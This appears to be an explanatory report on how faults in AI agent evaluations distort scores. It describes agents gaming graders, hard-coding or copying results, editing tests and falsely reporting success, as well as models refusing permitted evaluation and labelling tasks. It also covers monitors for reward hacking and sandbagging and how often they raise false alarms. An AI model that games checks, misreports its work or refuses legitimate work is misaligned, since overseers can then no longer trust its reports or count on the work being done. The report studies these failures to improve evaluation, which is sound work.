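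METR keeps records that allow it to correct scores. After a set of runs, it uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious ones, has several people review those, and changes scores where necessary. But METR describes this as a search for agents that gamed the task, and such a search is better at finding undeserved passes than undeserved failures. METR looks for undeserved failures earlier, when it tries out a model on a small set of development tasks. A scoring bug that affects only the main set of tasks could get past both checks.

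### Grading that was too strict

CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of a scientific paper from its code and data. In late 2025, HAL reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% on the hardest version. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini then ran the same model in a different scaffold, Claude Code, and got a much higher score. Carlini also noticed that the grader was rejecting correct answers.

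*CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, the HAL team's account from December 2025, separates the effect of the scaffold from that of the grading. Changing the scaffold raised the score from 42% to 78%, and correcting the grading raised it to 95%. Kirgis and colleagues describe the second step as a 17% underestimate, but the difference is 17 percentage points, or about 18% of the corrected score.

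The grading fault came from a sensible attempt to allow for small variations between runs. The benchmark's developers ran each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval, the range in which a fourth run should usually fall. With three results, the standard formula gives a range of about five standard deviations either side of the mean. If the three runs gave 0.912, 0.914 and 0.916, the standard deviation would be 0.002, and the grader would accept anything from about 0.904 to 0.924.

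If all three runs gave exactly 0.914, however, the standard deviation would be zero and the accepted range would be a single number. An agent that got 0.9140000001 because its computer rounded slightly differently would fail. The rule was therefore strictest for the most reproducible papers. Other tasks had vague instructions, and the grader rejected answers based on a reasonable reading of them.

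Because Opus 4.5's answers had been saved, the HAL team could check them by hand, and they marked eight affected tasks as correct. They also removed a task that nobody could complete any more because the paper's code had to download data from a web address that no longer worked.

*CORE-Bench Hard*, the public leaderboard, gives the automatic score as 77.78%, or 35 of 45 tasks, with ten failures. If all nine affected tasks had failed, regrading eight and removing one would leave one failure. But the HAL team reports two, and the leaderboard's corrected score of 95.5% matches 42 of 44, so one of the nine must already have counted as a pass. A list of the old and new verdicts for each task would show which one.

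The correction also makes the leaderboard harder to read, because it applies to only one entry:

| Model | CORE-Agent, automatic grading | Claude Code, automatic grading | Claude Code, checked by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% | Not listed |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% | Not listed |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% | Not listed |

The fair comparison between Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code is 78% against 62%, because Sonnet 4.5 may have lost points to the same grading errors. The HAL team also doesn't describe a similar check of the answers that passed. In their larger study, Kapoor and colleagues found agents on CORE-Bench that hard-coded plausible results instead of producing them. If Opus 4.5 did this in any of its passes, 95% would be too high. Corrections can only raise the score if only failures are checked, so anyone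 who corrects a grader should also check a sample of passes.

When the developers built CORE-Bench, the best agents scored about 20%, and the faults in the grading were much less apparent. As agents improve, a larger share of their remaining failures can come from faults in the test. For this reason, *CORE-Bench is solved* recommends checking the last unsolved tasks by hand.

### An error in the analysis

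METR has also corrected an error that made recent models look better than they were. The error was in the statistics rather than the harness, but readers would have had just as much reason to attribute the results to the models.

To estimate a time horizon, METR fits a curve to an agent's success rates on tasks of different lengths:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the probability of success, t is the time a human needs for the task, h is the time horizon and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability, and gives one half when t equals h. The software fits h and β to the results. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the old version also penalised large values of β, which made every curve a little too shallow. For the strongest models, a shallower curve reaches the 50% mark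 at a longer task length.

METR removed the penalty on 3 March 2026, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier models. The stored success rates were unaffected, so METR could recalculate every horizon without running an agent again. It lists the correction in its public updates.

The same analysis shows that a fault in a test can move a headline figure in an unexpected direction. Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that should have been very easy, so METR recalculated its time horizon as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this change could only improve the model's results, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Without the easy failures, the fitted curve was steeper and crossed the 50% mark at a shorter task length. The horizon for 80% reliability almost doubled, to more than two hours.

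If a harness bug had caused some of those easy failures, the transcripts would have made the model look less capable than it was, and the headline figure would have made it look more capable. A tester who repairs a harness therefore has to recalculate every published number, because removing false failures may not raise all of them.

### Safety findings

Evaluators seem to have publicly withdrawn or weakened very few findings of deception, sabotage or disobedience because of a harness bug. None of the corrections above concerns such a finding. The closest documented examples are tests whose instructions or answer key could make an obedient agent look disobedient.

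One case comes from AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks. The benchmark tells the agent to return a blank answer if it can't find the information it needs. HAL's scaffold told the agent to return an answer anyway and set a separate field to "false". Kapoor and colleagues found that models sometimes returned an explanation of why they had no answer, which the grader treated as their answer, lowering the scores. Someone who checked the output only against the benchmark's instructions would conclude that the model had ignored a simple formatting rule. Reading the full prompt would show them that the two sets of instructions conflicted.

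AssistantBench includes an instruction not to guess. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes found the right information but gave no answer because it wasn't sure the information was sufficient. The score made this look like a failure to find the information, but the transcript showed that the model had followed the instruction more strictly than the benchmark's designers probably intended.

The faults in TauBench Airline could have led to a more serious misreading. In nine of its 50 tasks, Kirgis and colleagues found that the answer key conflicted with the policy the agent was supposed to follow. Some of these keys required the agent to cancel a booking when the policy didn't allow it, so an agent that obeyed the policy would fail and one that broke it could pass. When Kirgis and colleagues later measured how often customers could talk agents into breaking the policy, they used only tasks that had passed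 their check for errors. Otherwise, some of the apparent violations might have been what the answer key required.

The small number of public retractions is weak evidence that safety findings are sound. Evaluators who find a bug before publishing can fix it and rerun the test, so the public never hears of the original finding. Safety tests also often use custom scenarios, so outsiders have fewer independent scores to compare than they do for a popular coding benchmark.

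A bug can do more damage to a safety finding than to a pass rate. Kirgis and colleagues note that a safety analysis may need only a few incidents to support its conclusion. On a benchmark with hundreds of tasks, a fault that affects three runs barely changes the pass rate. If three runs are the only evidence that an agent sabotaged its work, the same fault could invalidate the finding. Anyone who reports such incidents therefore has good reason to publish the complete record of each one, including the exact requests to the model.

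### A fault in a deployed product

People can make the same mistake outside tests. In August and early September 2025, many users of Claude complained that its answers had got worse, and some suspected that Anthropic had weakened the models to save computing power. In a postmortem that September, Anthropic traced the decline to three overlapping infrastructure bugs and said it never lowers quality because of demand.

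One of the bugs sent some requests to servers that Anthropic had configured for much longer conversations. In the worst hour, it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters in English replies. Anthropic's own evaluations had not caught the problems, and its privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could read, so specific examples that users chose to report were especially useful.

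A tester who used the same service that August could have recorded the right model name and settings in the manifest and still received some replies from the wrong servers. The manifest would not have shown this, because only the provider knows which server handled a request. If the tester had kept the provider's identifier for each request, the provider could later have worked out which runs were affected.

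### Why cases don't give a rate

Case reports can't show how common such errors are, because evaluators notice some kinds of fault much more easily than others. A fault that stops the software usually gets repaired before anyone publishes a score. For example, when OpenAI removed an option from its interface for two models, several of HAL's scaffolds broke, and Kapoor and colleagues fixed them during the project. Faults that produce a plausible score are more dangerous, and people tend to find them only when something else prompts a closer look.

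Buleandra's nine-point gain was large enough to justify checking. The errors in CORE-Bench were found after an outsider tried another scaffold. A fault that raised a score by two points, in the direction everyone expected, would probably go unnoticed. Evaluators also rarely report how many results they checked and found to be sound, so the known cases can't be converted into a rate. Estimating one requires systematically reading many transcripts, including those behind results that nobody had reason to doubt.

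## What large reviews of transcripts have found

Several groups have reviewed transcripts on this scale, usually with language models doing most of the reading. They have found refusals, faulty tasks, tool errors and cheating, some at surprisingly high rates. But they rarely count the same thing, so most of the rates can't be compared directly.

### Refusals that looked like failures

For *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations by Analysing Transcripts* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute reviewed 6,390 transcripts from its own cybersecurity tests. Nine models from two developers each attempted 71 tasks ten times. Each task was a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the agent must find a secret string (the flag) by breaking into a deliberately vulnerable system or analysing its files. The institute gave the models code names, A1 to A4 and B1 to B5, in order of release.

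Dubois and colleagues, several of whom work at the institute, later set out a seven-step method for this kind of review. The cybersecurity study followed most of it:

1. *Define the purpose.* The institute wanted to know whether its pass rates reflected what the models could really do.
2. *Prepare a database of logs.* All the runs used Inspect, so the transcripts had a common format, and every model had the same number of attempts at every task.
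3. *Explore the logs.* Reviewers read a sample of failed transcripts from ten tasks, then plotted the lengths of all 6,390. About 30% of B4's transcripts were around 800 messages long, which looked odd.
4. *Refine the question.* The broad question about pass rates became narrower ones, such as whether a model had refused outright or had gradually stopped trying.
5. *Develop a scanner*, meaning a program or model that searches transcripts for a particular sign. The institute searched for keywords and had GPT-4.1 look for statements such as a claim that the task was impossible. GPT-4.1 was more reliable when it read one message at a time than when it read a whole transcript.
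6. *Validate the scanner* against human labels. The institute only spot-checked GPT-4.1's labels, and acknowledged that a statistical check would have been better.
7. *Use the results.* The institute concluded that it couldn't say whether B4 was able to solve the tasks it had refused.

In B4's unusually long transcripts, 95% of the model's messages were refusals. B4 usually entered these refusals into the tool for submitting flags, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The harness treated each refusal as a wrong answer and prompted the model to continue.

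B5 used a standard refusal phrase in 10% of its transcripts, and 31% contained a notice that the model had violated its developer's usage policy. UK AISI's shorter summary of the study attributes these two figures to different agents and leaves out B4's 30% refusal rate, so anyone who read only the summary would think the highest refusal rate was 10%.

Other models gave up without refusing. On ten tasks that no model had solved, B1, B2 and B3 called the task unsolvable, asked for more information or gave the user instructions in 20% to 60% of their messages. The tools seem to have worked, since every model managed to call each of them and very few calls were malformed. But these three models included a tool call in fewer than 75% of their messages, although the scaffold was designed for one in every message. The institute also did not establish why A3 and A4 hardly reasoned at all, even though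 it had set reasoning effort to "high" for all the reasoning models.

The review has large gaps. Scanning 90 failed transcripts with GPT-4.1 cost about £300. At that price, scanning all 6,390 transcripts would have cost about £21,000, though successful runs are shorter and cost less to scan. The scan left out the models' reasoning and tool calls. The institute also didn't rerun the refused tasks with a different prompt, so nobody knows how much B4's score would have risen.

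### Half the tasks in one benchmark

Kirgis and colleagues looked for faults in the tasks themselves. They ran 13 models on TauBench Airline and scored each agent by the share of tasks it passed in all five attempts. This score is strict because an agent that passes a task 80% of the time will pass it five times in a row only about 33% of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

The researchers began with tasks that agents passed less than 5% of the time, especially those where the more capable agents did relatively worse. From these tasks they developed a rubric for deciding whether a failure was the agent's fault. If the agent had obeyed the airline's policy and reasonably followed the customer's request, the reviewer looked for an error in the task. Two language models applied the rubric, and the researchers then checked the tasks by hand.

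The reviewers found problems in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine had answer keys that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. In one task, for example, the tool for upgrading a passenger's cabin changed the price but not the cabin.

Without the 25 faulty tasks, the average score across the models rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, so the average on the faulty tasks must have been about 1.6% (2 × 20.8 − 40.0). The evidence that these tasks were faulty comes from the check of each one. The rise alone doesn't prove it, because removing the tasks that agents fail most often raises the average on any benchmark.

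Kirgis and colleagues learned only after finishing their own analysis that a team at Amazon had already checked the same 50 tasks by hand and flagged 24. Twenty tasks appear on both teams' lists, and nine appear on only one. The overall share of about half is therefore well supported, but the verdict on any one task is less certain. Both language models flagged more tasks than either team did.

The rubric applied only to failed runs, so it would have missed any fault that let bad work pass. The total number of faulty tasks could be higher.

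In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer pressed the agent to break the airline's policy. The transcripts showed that GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although their scores were roughly equal.

### Tool errors and environmental barriers

Kapoor and colleagues had GPT-5 label events in 1,634 transcripts from three benchmarks. The runs came from 36 combinations of model and scaffold. The table gives the share of runs that contained each event at least once.

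| Event | Outcome of run | AssistantBench | SciCode | CORE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-use failure | Failed | 32.1% | 97.7% | 89.7% |
| Tool-use failure | Successful | 24.5% | 100% | 83.9% |
| Environmental barrier | Failed | 56.4% | 43.8% | 40.3% |
| Environmental barrier | Successful | 2.3% | 28.0% | 10.6% |
| Instruction violation | Failed | 67.0% | 10.5% | 62.8% |
| Instruction violation | Successful | 44.7% | 0% | 28.1% |

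On SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, every successful run contained a tool error, so the presence of an error is almost no help in explaining why an agent failed there. A SciCode run received the tool error label for a single error, but an AssistantBench run received it only if the agent repeated the same failed action without adapting. The labels therefore don't show that agents use tools better on AssistantBench.

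An environmental barrier is a problem such as a missing software package or a crashed browser. On AssistantBench, barriers were about 25 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones, but much of this difference comes from how barriers were defined. GPT-5 could apply the label only to runs that ended without a final answer, and such a run can hardly succeed.

The CORE-Bench figures are better evidence that barriers matter, since barriers were almost four times as common in failed runs as in successful ones. When Kapoor and colleagues controlled for the model, the task and other events across the three benchmarks, a barrier was associated with 45% lower odds of success (95% interval, 29% to 58%).

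The researchers caution that removing a barrier might only have exposed the agent's next mistake. They couldn't afford to rerun the agents from each point of failure to find out. People checked samples of GPT-5's other labels, but not its labels for barriers or tool errors, so the rates for those two are less certain than their decimal places suggest.

### Copied solutions and gamed graders

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, searched its old test logs for cheating. In *Cheating on AI agent evaluations* (2025), Hamin and Edelman define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how it works. They distinguish *solution contamination*, where the agent finds information that reveals the solution, from *grader gaming*, where it satisfies the automatic grader without doing the intended task.

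| Benchmark | Kind of cheating | Runs that passed by cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (cybersecurity challenges) | Solution contamination | At least 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Solution contamination | At least 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Grader gaming | At least 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's internal version (known software vulnerabilities) | Grader gaming | At least 4.8% |

These averages combine models with very different rates. According to CAISI's detailed results, five models each attempted 498 SWE-bench tasks once. All five cases of grader gaming came from o4-mini, a rate of 1% for that model. Both cases of contamination came from o3. The CVE-Bench rate is based on only 15 tasks, and several models found the same loopholes in some of them, so closing a few loopholes could sharply reduce the rate.

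Unsuccessful attempts to cheat were much more common. All 14 models in one comparison tried at least once to guess a Cybench flag, and none succeeded. On SWE-bench, some agents edited the tests, but the harness restores the originals before grading. These attempts did not inflate scores, but a reviewer studying the agents' propensity to cheat should count them.

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes how its staff built the search. They started with language models that flagged too much, then refined the rules by reading the flagged runs. Giving the models each task's intended solution made them considerably more reliable. People confirmed every successful case in the results, but they could have missed cases the models didn't flag, so the rates are lower bounds.

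The instructions were partly to blame. CAISI had not told agents that they couldn't look up Cybench answers online, so it is debatable whether an agent that did so was cheating. CAISI has since clarified its rules, which also reduced false alarms in the search, and decided to run coding tests offline. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* notes that several of these lessons went into the seven-step method.

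CAISI's logs came from models that are now old. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), which tests agents on very long software projects, reports signs of cheating in 15.4% of the 526 failures that its researchers attributed to the agent. The share was 57% for GPT-5.5 in the Terminus scaffold (24 of 42 failures), 24% for GPT-5.5 in Codex, and zero for Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code. The gap between the two GPT-5.5 figures suggests that the scaffold affects how often a model cheats, although 42 failures is a small sample. The researchers labelled a failure as cheating whenever they found any sign of it, even if another cause also fit.

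### Which rates can be set side by side

| Review | Sample | What the main rate counts | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | 6,390 attempts at 71 tasks; GPT-4.1 read only a subset | Transcripts or messages with a refusal | Problems visible only in reasoning or tool calls |
| Kirgis and colleagues | 50 tasks, 13 models | Faulty tasks | Faults that let bad work pass |
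| Kapoor and colleagues | 1,634 runs on three benchmarks | Runs containing an event | Whether the event changed the result |
| CAISI | Old logs from three benchmarks | Runs that passed by cheating | Cheating that the search didn't flag |
| *SWE-Marathon* | 526 failures | Failures with a sign of cheating | Cheating in runs that passed |

Comparisons are safest within one review, where every model attempted the same tasks and the reviewers applied the same rule. Readers can compare B4's refusal rate with B5's, and o4-mini's cheating rate on SWE-bench with o3's. Kirgis and colleagues found 25 faulty tasks and Amazon found 24, and these counts are also comparable because both teams checked the same 50 tasks.

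CAISI's rates for different benchmarks are harder to compare, because the logs covered different models and different numbers of attempts. CAISI's 0.2% and *SWE-Marathon*'s 15.4% are even less comparable, because the first is the share of all runs that passed by cheating and the second is the share of failures that showed any sign of it. The almost eightyfold difference therefore doesn't show that cheating increased, since the same benchmark could have both rates at the same time.

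Samples chosen because something looked wrong can't provide a general rate. The finding that three models gave up in 20% to 60% of their messages comes from ten tasks that no model had solved, where giving up was most likely. *SWE-Marathon*'s figure covers only failures. These samples help identify what kinds of problem exist, but the rates would probably be lower across all runs.

A type of failure can make up a small share of all instances and still affect many analyses. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) reports 12,712 instances of 45 failure patterns in 800 analyses of research agents' work, and attributes only 7.9% of the instances to poor engineering. That is about 1,000 instances, or more than one per analysis on average, so every one of the 800 could have contained an engineering failure.

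### How much of the trouble lay in the test

None of these reviews measures what share of all failures came from the test rather than the agent, but the TauBench figures allow a rough estimate for one benchmark. On average, agents fell short of a perfect score by 98.4 points on the 25 faulty tasks and by 60 points on the 25 sound ones. The faulty tasks therefore account for 98.4 / (98.4 + 60), or 62%, of the total shortfall.

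However, agents would have failed some of those tasks even without the faults. If they had scored 40% on repaired versions, as they did on the sound tasks, the faults would have lowered their scores by 38.4 points per faulty task, which accounts for 24% of the total shortfall. A reasonable estimate is therefore that faults in the test caused between a quarter and three-fifths of the shortfall, assuming the remaining tasks were sound.

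Other benchmarks seem to have fewer faulty tasks. Terminal-Bench's developers repaired 28 of 89 tasks, and the HAL team corrected or removed nine of 45 in CORE-Bench. Even these shares may be higher than usual, because people are more likely to check a benchmark that already looks wrong.

In the runs that Kapoor and colleagues reviewed, 40% to 56% of failures involved a barrier in the environment. The environment was probably responsible for a smaller share, since some agents succeeded despite a barrier. Whether a barrier counts as a fault in the test also depends on what the test is for. For example, a website that blocks automated visitors gets in the way of a test of reasoning but is a realistic obstacle in a test of web browsing.

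Some problems can't be attributed wholly to the agent or to the test. B4's refusals were the model's own behaviour, but they were not evidence that it lacked the skill. B5's policy notices came from its developer's safeguards, which are separate from both the model's reasoning and the institute's test. Cheating succeeds only when the test has a loophole and the agent uses it.

### Exact counts and unsupported claims

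Even a large and precise record can lead people to the wrong conclusion. Bosch (2026), in *Precise Records, Unstable Meanings*, audited 41,495 transcript files and six other streams of data from one coding-agent system over twelve weeks. The counts were exact, but several natural interpretations of them did not hold up:

| What the records contained | Tempting conclusion | What the audit found |
|---|---|---|
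| 87 files that each spanned more than eight hours | The agent worked for more than eight hours at a stretch 87 times | Without its longest pause, the span fell below eight hours in 46 of the files |
| 28,055 entries in a log of "claims" | The agent completed thousands of tasks | Software had generated 27,938 automatically while retrieving information; the other 117 didn't establish completed tasks either |
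| 20,860 of 31,904 scored turns flagged as anomalous | The agent misbehaved in 65% of its turns | Nobody had independently labelled the turns, so the figure shows only how often the detector flagged something |

These errors arose when people gave a file, a log entry or a flag a broader meaning than it had. A hash chain would not have helped, because nothing in the records was false or missing. Bosch proposes eight checks before anyone bases a claim on such data: what produced the record, what unit it counts, what concept the claim is about, which population and period it covers, what the denominator is, whether anyone has validated the measure, and whether handling gaps differently changes the result.

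Bosch is the audit's only author and studied a single deployment, so the results can't show how common such mistakes are. Bosch's company, Hermes Labs, sells AI reliability services, which gives it an interest in the problem. But the arithmetic is simple, and the same checks are useful for the larger reviews. B5's policy notices, for instance, appeared in 31% of its transcripts, but one notice in a run of several hundred messages was enough to count, so the figure isn't the share of tasks B5 refused. A check of B5's individual messages with GPT-4.1 found hardly any refusals.

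## Deciding whether the model or the test is at fault

Transcripts can show that a run went wrong, but someone still has to decide whether the model or the harness caused it. The score should stand if the model made the mistake, but if the harness caused it, the tester has to fix the harness and rerun the test. In most studies, people or language models read the transcript and judge which was at fault. Changing one part of the set-up and rerunning the test takes more work but usually gives much better evidence.

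### Categories of fault

A list of faults is most useful when each category identifies the part that needs repair. According to *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026), lists organised around tasks mostly describe what went wrong, not where in the software the fault began. The paper's scheme links each fault to a component, a visible symptom and a root cause. In the calendar run, the symptom was an edit to the wrong file, the component was the part of the scaffold that manages the model's context, and the likely root cause was a setting that cleared the README text. If faults were classified by symptom alone, this run would fall under "ignored instructions".

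*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) also sorts faults by component, and recommends checking the test software before blaming the model. Testers can sometimes do this without interpreting the model's behaviour. *cua-speedrun* (2026) is a speed benchmark for agents that operate a desktop computer. Its developers built a practice application that records the key presses and mouse actions it receives. If the model issues a click on a button but the application records the click somewhere else, the infrastructure is at fault.

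Some failures are caused by the model and the harness in combination. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite a study of failures that occurred only when a particular model behaviour met a particular weakness in the harness. In their own experiment, they combined four general-purpose harnesses with four main models and collected 52,168 runs, including some from other set-ups. The ranking of the harnesses changed with the model and the benchmark. Some pairs also finished their runs properly more or less often than the averages for the model and the harness would predict. Reviewers can't correctly classify a failure with a combined cause on a form that only lets them choose "model" or "harness".

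### Agreement beyond chance

Researchers usually evaluate a judge by comparing its verdicts with people's, but the raw percentage of matching verdicts can be misleading. If 90 of 100 failures are the agent's fault, a judge that blames the agent every time will be right in 90% of cases without reading anything. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases in which the two sides agree, and pₑ is the share in which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them gives each verdict. *Veritas* (2026), which uses kappa to evaluate automatically written graders, explains that it is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level and negative for anything worse. In these invented examples, a person and a judge each review the same 100 failed runs:

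| | Faults evenly split | Mostly the agent's fault | Judge always blames the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both blame the agent | 45 | 85 | 90 |
| Both blame the test | 45 | 5 | 0 |
| Only the person blames the test | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Only the judge blames the test | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Agreement | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 82% | 90% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0 |

In the middle example, each side blames the agent in 90 cases and the test in 10. Chance agreement is therefore 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44.

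### How well judges assign blame

In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Hu, Shukla and Huang had people decide whether failures on a software benchmark came from the agent or from a defect in the task. They then built AutoTriage, in which a language model investigates the same failures. They tried each of three models with the text alone, with read-only access, and with a sandbox where it could run code and tests. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports a similar study of agents that operate a computer through its screen. People and two language models decided whether each failure was genuine, a success the grader had rejected, or the result of a broken task.

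| Study | Whose verdicts | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | People with each other | – | 0.93 |
| Hu and colleagues | People with the best judge | – | 0.83 |
| *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* | Two groups of people | 86% | 0.59 |
| *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* | People with language models | 76–82% | 0.19–0.32 |
| *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* | Two language models | 93% | 0.71 |

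The best judge in the software study was GPT-5.2 Codex with the sandbox. A judge of code can often settle a question by running the tests, which probably explains part of the difference between the two studies. Verdicts on computer use also seem harder in general, since even the two groups of people often disagreed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* reports a figure in between, a kappa of 0.76 between people's category labels and those of the strongest of four automated judges.

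Which way a judge errs matters as much as how often. Hu and colleagues found that weaker models, as judges, blamed the task too often because they built plausible defences of the agent instead of looking for the root cause. A tester who dropped every task that such a judge called defective would inflate the agent's score.

Missing evidence can push verdicts the other way, making agents look worse. With the screenshots removed and the rest of the record unchanged, one judge in the computer-use study found 8 wrongly rejected successes instead of 14, and the other found 6 instead of 10.

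Agreement between two language models is weak evidence that either is right. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which tests whether agents take planted shortcuts, used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 as judges. They agreed on 93.6% of runs, with a kappa of 0.87. The researchers then collected human labels, mostly for difficult cases. The judges agreed on 23 of the labelled runs, but the human label matched theirs on only 18 of those. Two judges can clearly make the same mistake, though they would probably match human labels more often in a random sample.

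The way people check the labels also affects the result. In *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026), a test of agents in many languages, fluent speakers confirmed 84 of 91 labels attributing a failure to the agent. They could see the automatic label before giving their own, and they saw selected evidence instead of the full transcript, both of which make agreement easier. Even so, they confirmed only 68% of the labels for Japanese, where several failures attributed to the agent turned out to be translation errors.

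### Why most flags can be false

A judge with a good kappa can still produce mostly false alarms if the behaviour it looks for is rare. The clearest evidence comes from judges that look for *reward hacking*, in which an agent cheats on a task to get a passing score, and *sandbagging*, in which it hides what it can do. METR (2025) published agent transcripts with human labels for such behaviour, and found that the best judges caught about 80% to 90% of cases while wrongly flagging 5% of the other runs.

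Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, repeated METR's tests with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. At the same 5% false-positive rate, the strongest judges caught nearly all of the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* puts the reward-hacking figure at about 98%. The sandbagging result is less informative about real cases because researchers typically produced the sandbagging examples by telling a model to sabotage the task and then editing that instruction out of its reasoning.

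Suppose a tester uses a judge with these rates on 10,000 runs. The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how many of the runs contain cheating:

| Share of runs with cheating | Cheating runs | Caught (98%) | False alarms (5% of the rest) | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 1,960 | 400 | 83% |
| 2% | 200 | 196 | 490 | 29% |
| 0.2% | 20 | About 20 | 499 | 4% |

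The lowest rate is CAISI's, for successful grader gaming on SWE-bench Verified. At that rate, a reviewer would have to read about 26 flagged runs to find one real case. OpenTools reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. A judge with these rates would produce that ratio if about 3.3% of runs contained cheating.

Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, describes a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. If so, a larger share of the flags that reviewers check will be false, even if the judges are as accurate as before.

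For the same reason, a judge's *precision* (the share of its flags that are correct) doesn't carry over from a balanced sample to ordinary runs. The judges in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) had a precision of 91% and caught 86% of positive cases. But slightly more than half of the cases were positive, and the published figures imply that the judges wrongly flagged about 10% of the negative ones. If only 2% of cases had been positive, the same error rates would have given a precision of about 15%.

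Hall and Thompson conclude that the judges they could test aren't a feasible way to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is. The second conclusion holds only if the tester knows the false-positive rate precisely. A tester can estimate the true rate p from the share of runs flagged, f:

p = (f − 0.05) / (0.98 − 0.05)

If the tester assumes a false-positive rate of 5% and the judge flags 6.86% of runs, the estimate is that 2% of runs contain cheating. But if the judge's real false-positive rate on these runs is 6%, the estimate will be too high. It will be about 3% when 2% of runs contain cheating, and 1.3% when only 0.2% do, which is more than six times the true rate. The tester therefore needs human labels from the same benchmark and harness, including labels for many runs that the judge didn't flag.

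Some judges also return no verdict. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 refused to label the logs in Hall and Thompson's study. The main measure in *Veritas* counts a missing verdict as a wrong one, so a judge can't improve its result by skipping cases.

### A claim of passing tests with no test output

In a hypothetical case, an agent fixes another bug in the calendar library and ends with the message "all tests passed". The transcript contains no test output, and when the tester runs the tests on the submitted code, one of them fails. The agent may have made up the result, or the harness may have lost the output.

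The agent may have fabricated the result. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. One agent said it had converted a set of tests when it had deleted one that it couldn't convert. But the harness faults described earlier make a lost result plausible too.

The cheapest check is to compare the raw requests and replies with the rendered transcript:

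| Finding in the raw traffic | What it implies |
|---|---|
| A request contained the test output | The logging or the viewer dropped it, so the tester should read the output and see whether the claim was honest |
| The model called the test command, but the next request contained an empty result | The harness lost the output, and the model made its claim without evidence |
| The model never called the test command | The model probably made up the result, unless the harness had failed to offer it the tool |
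| Nobody kept the requests | The tester can't yet tell, and should log them in a rerun |

When the tester finds an empty result, the next step is to compare the run's manifest with the one from the last run in which test output appeared. Suppose the two manifests differ only in the scaffold's commit, and the new code returns nothing when a result is too long. If several tags had differed, the tester would have to try each change separately. If none had, the cause could be something outside the manifest, such as an update by the model's provider.

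This makes the new code the most likely cause of the lost output, but it doesn't prove that the lost output led to the false claim. The model might have written "all tests passed" even if it had seen the failure. To find out, the tester replays the recorded steps up to the test command, then has the model continue 20 times with the empty result and 20 times with the real output restored. The model falsely claims success in 17 of the 20 continuations with the empty result and in 1 of the 20 with the real output. If restoring the output had no effect, a drop this large would occur by chance about once in five million experiments.

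The tester needs the 20 continuations with the fault still in place because the original claim came from a single run. Without them, the tester couldn't tell whether the repair had worked or the original claim had been a fluke. Even after the repair, the model may still make false claims fairly often, since 1 false claim in 20 gives a 95% interval of about 0.1% to 25% for the true rate.

*DoVer* (2025) automates experiments of this kind for systems with several agents. It forms a hypothesis about why a run failed, intervenes and runs the system again. On tasks from two benchmarks, it turned 18% to 28% of failed runs into successes and confirmed or refuted 30% to 60% of its hypotheses. A success after one intervention is weak evidence for the hypothesis, since the system might have succeeded on a second attempt without the intervention.

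Researchers also use replay to create failures with a known cause. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 of them, each made by replaying a successful run exactly up to some point and then injecting a fault. *AgenTracer*, which also combines replay with injected faults, reports that strong reasoning models generally identify the responsible agent or step less than 10% of the time. Injected faults may not resemble natural ones, but a result this low is a good reason not to rely only on reading transcripts.

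### Changing the model, then the harness

The tester now gives a second model the same recorded steps, again 20 times with each version of the result:

| False claims of success | Empty result | Real output |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Second model | 2 of 20 | 1 of 20 |

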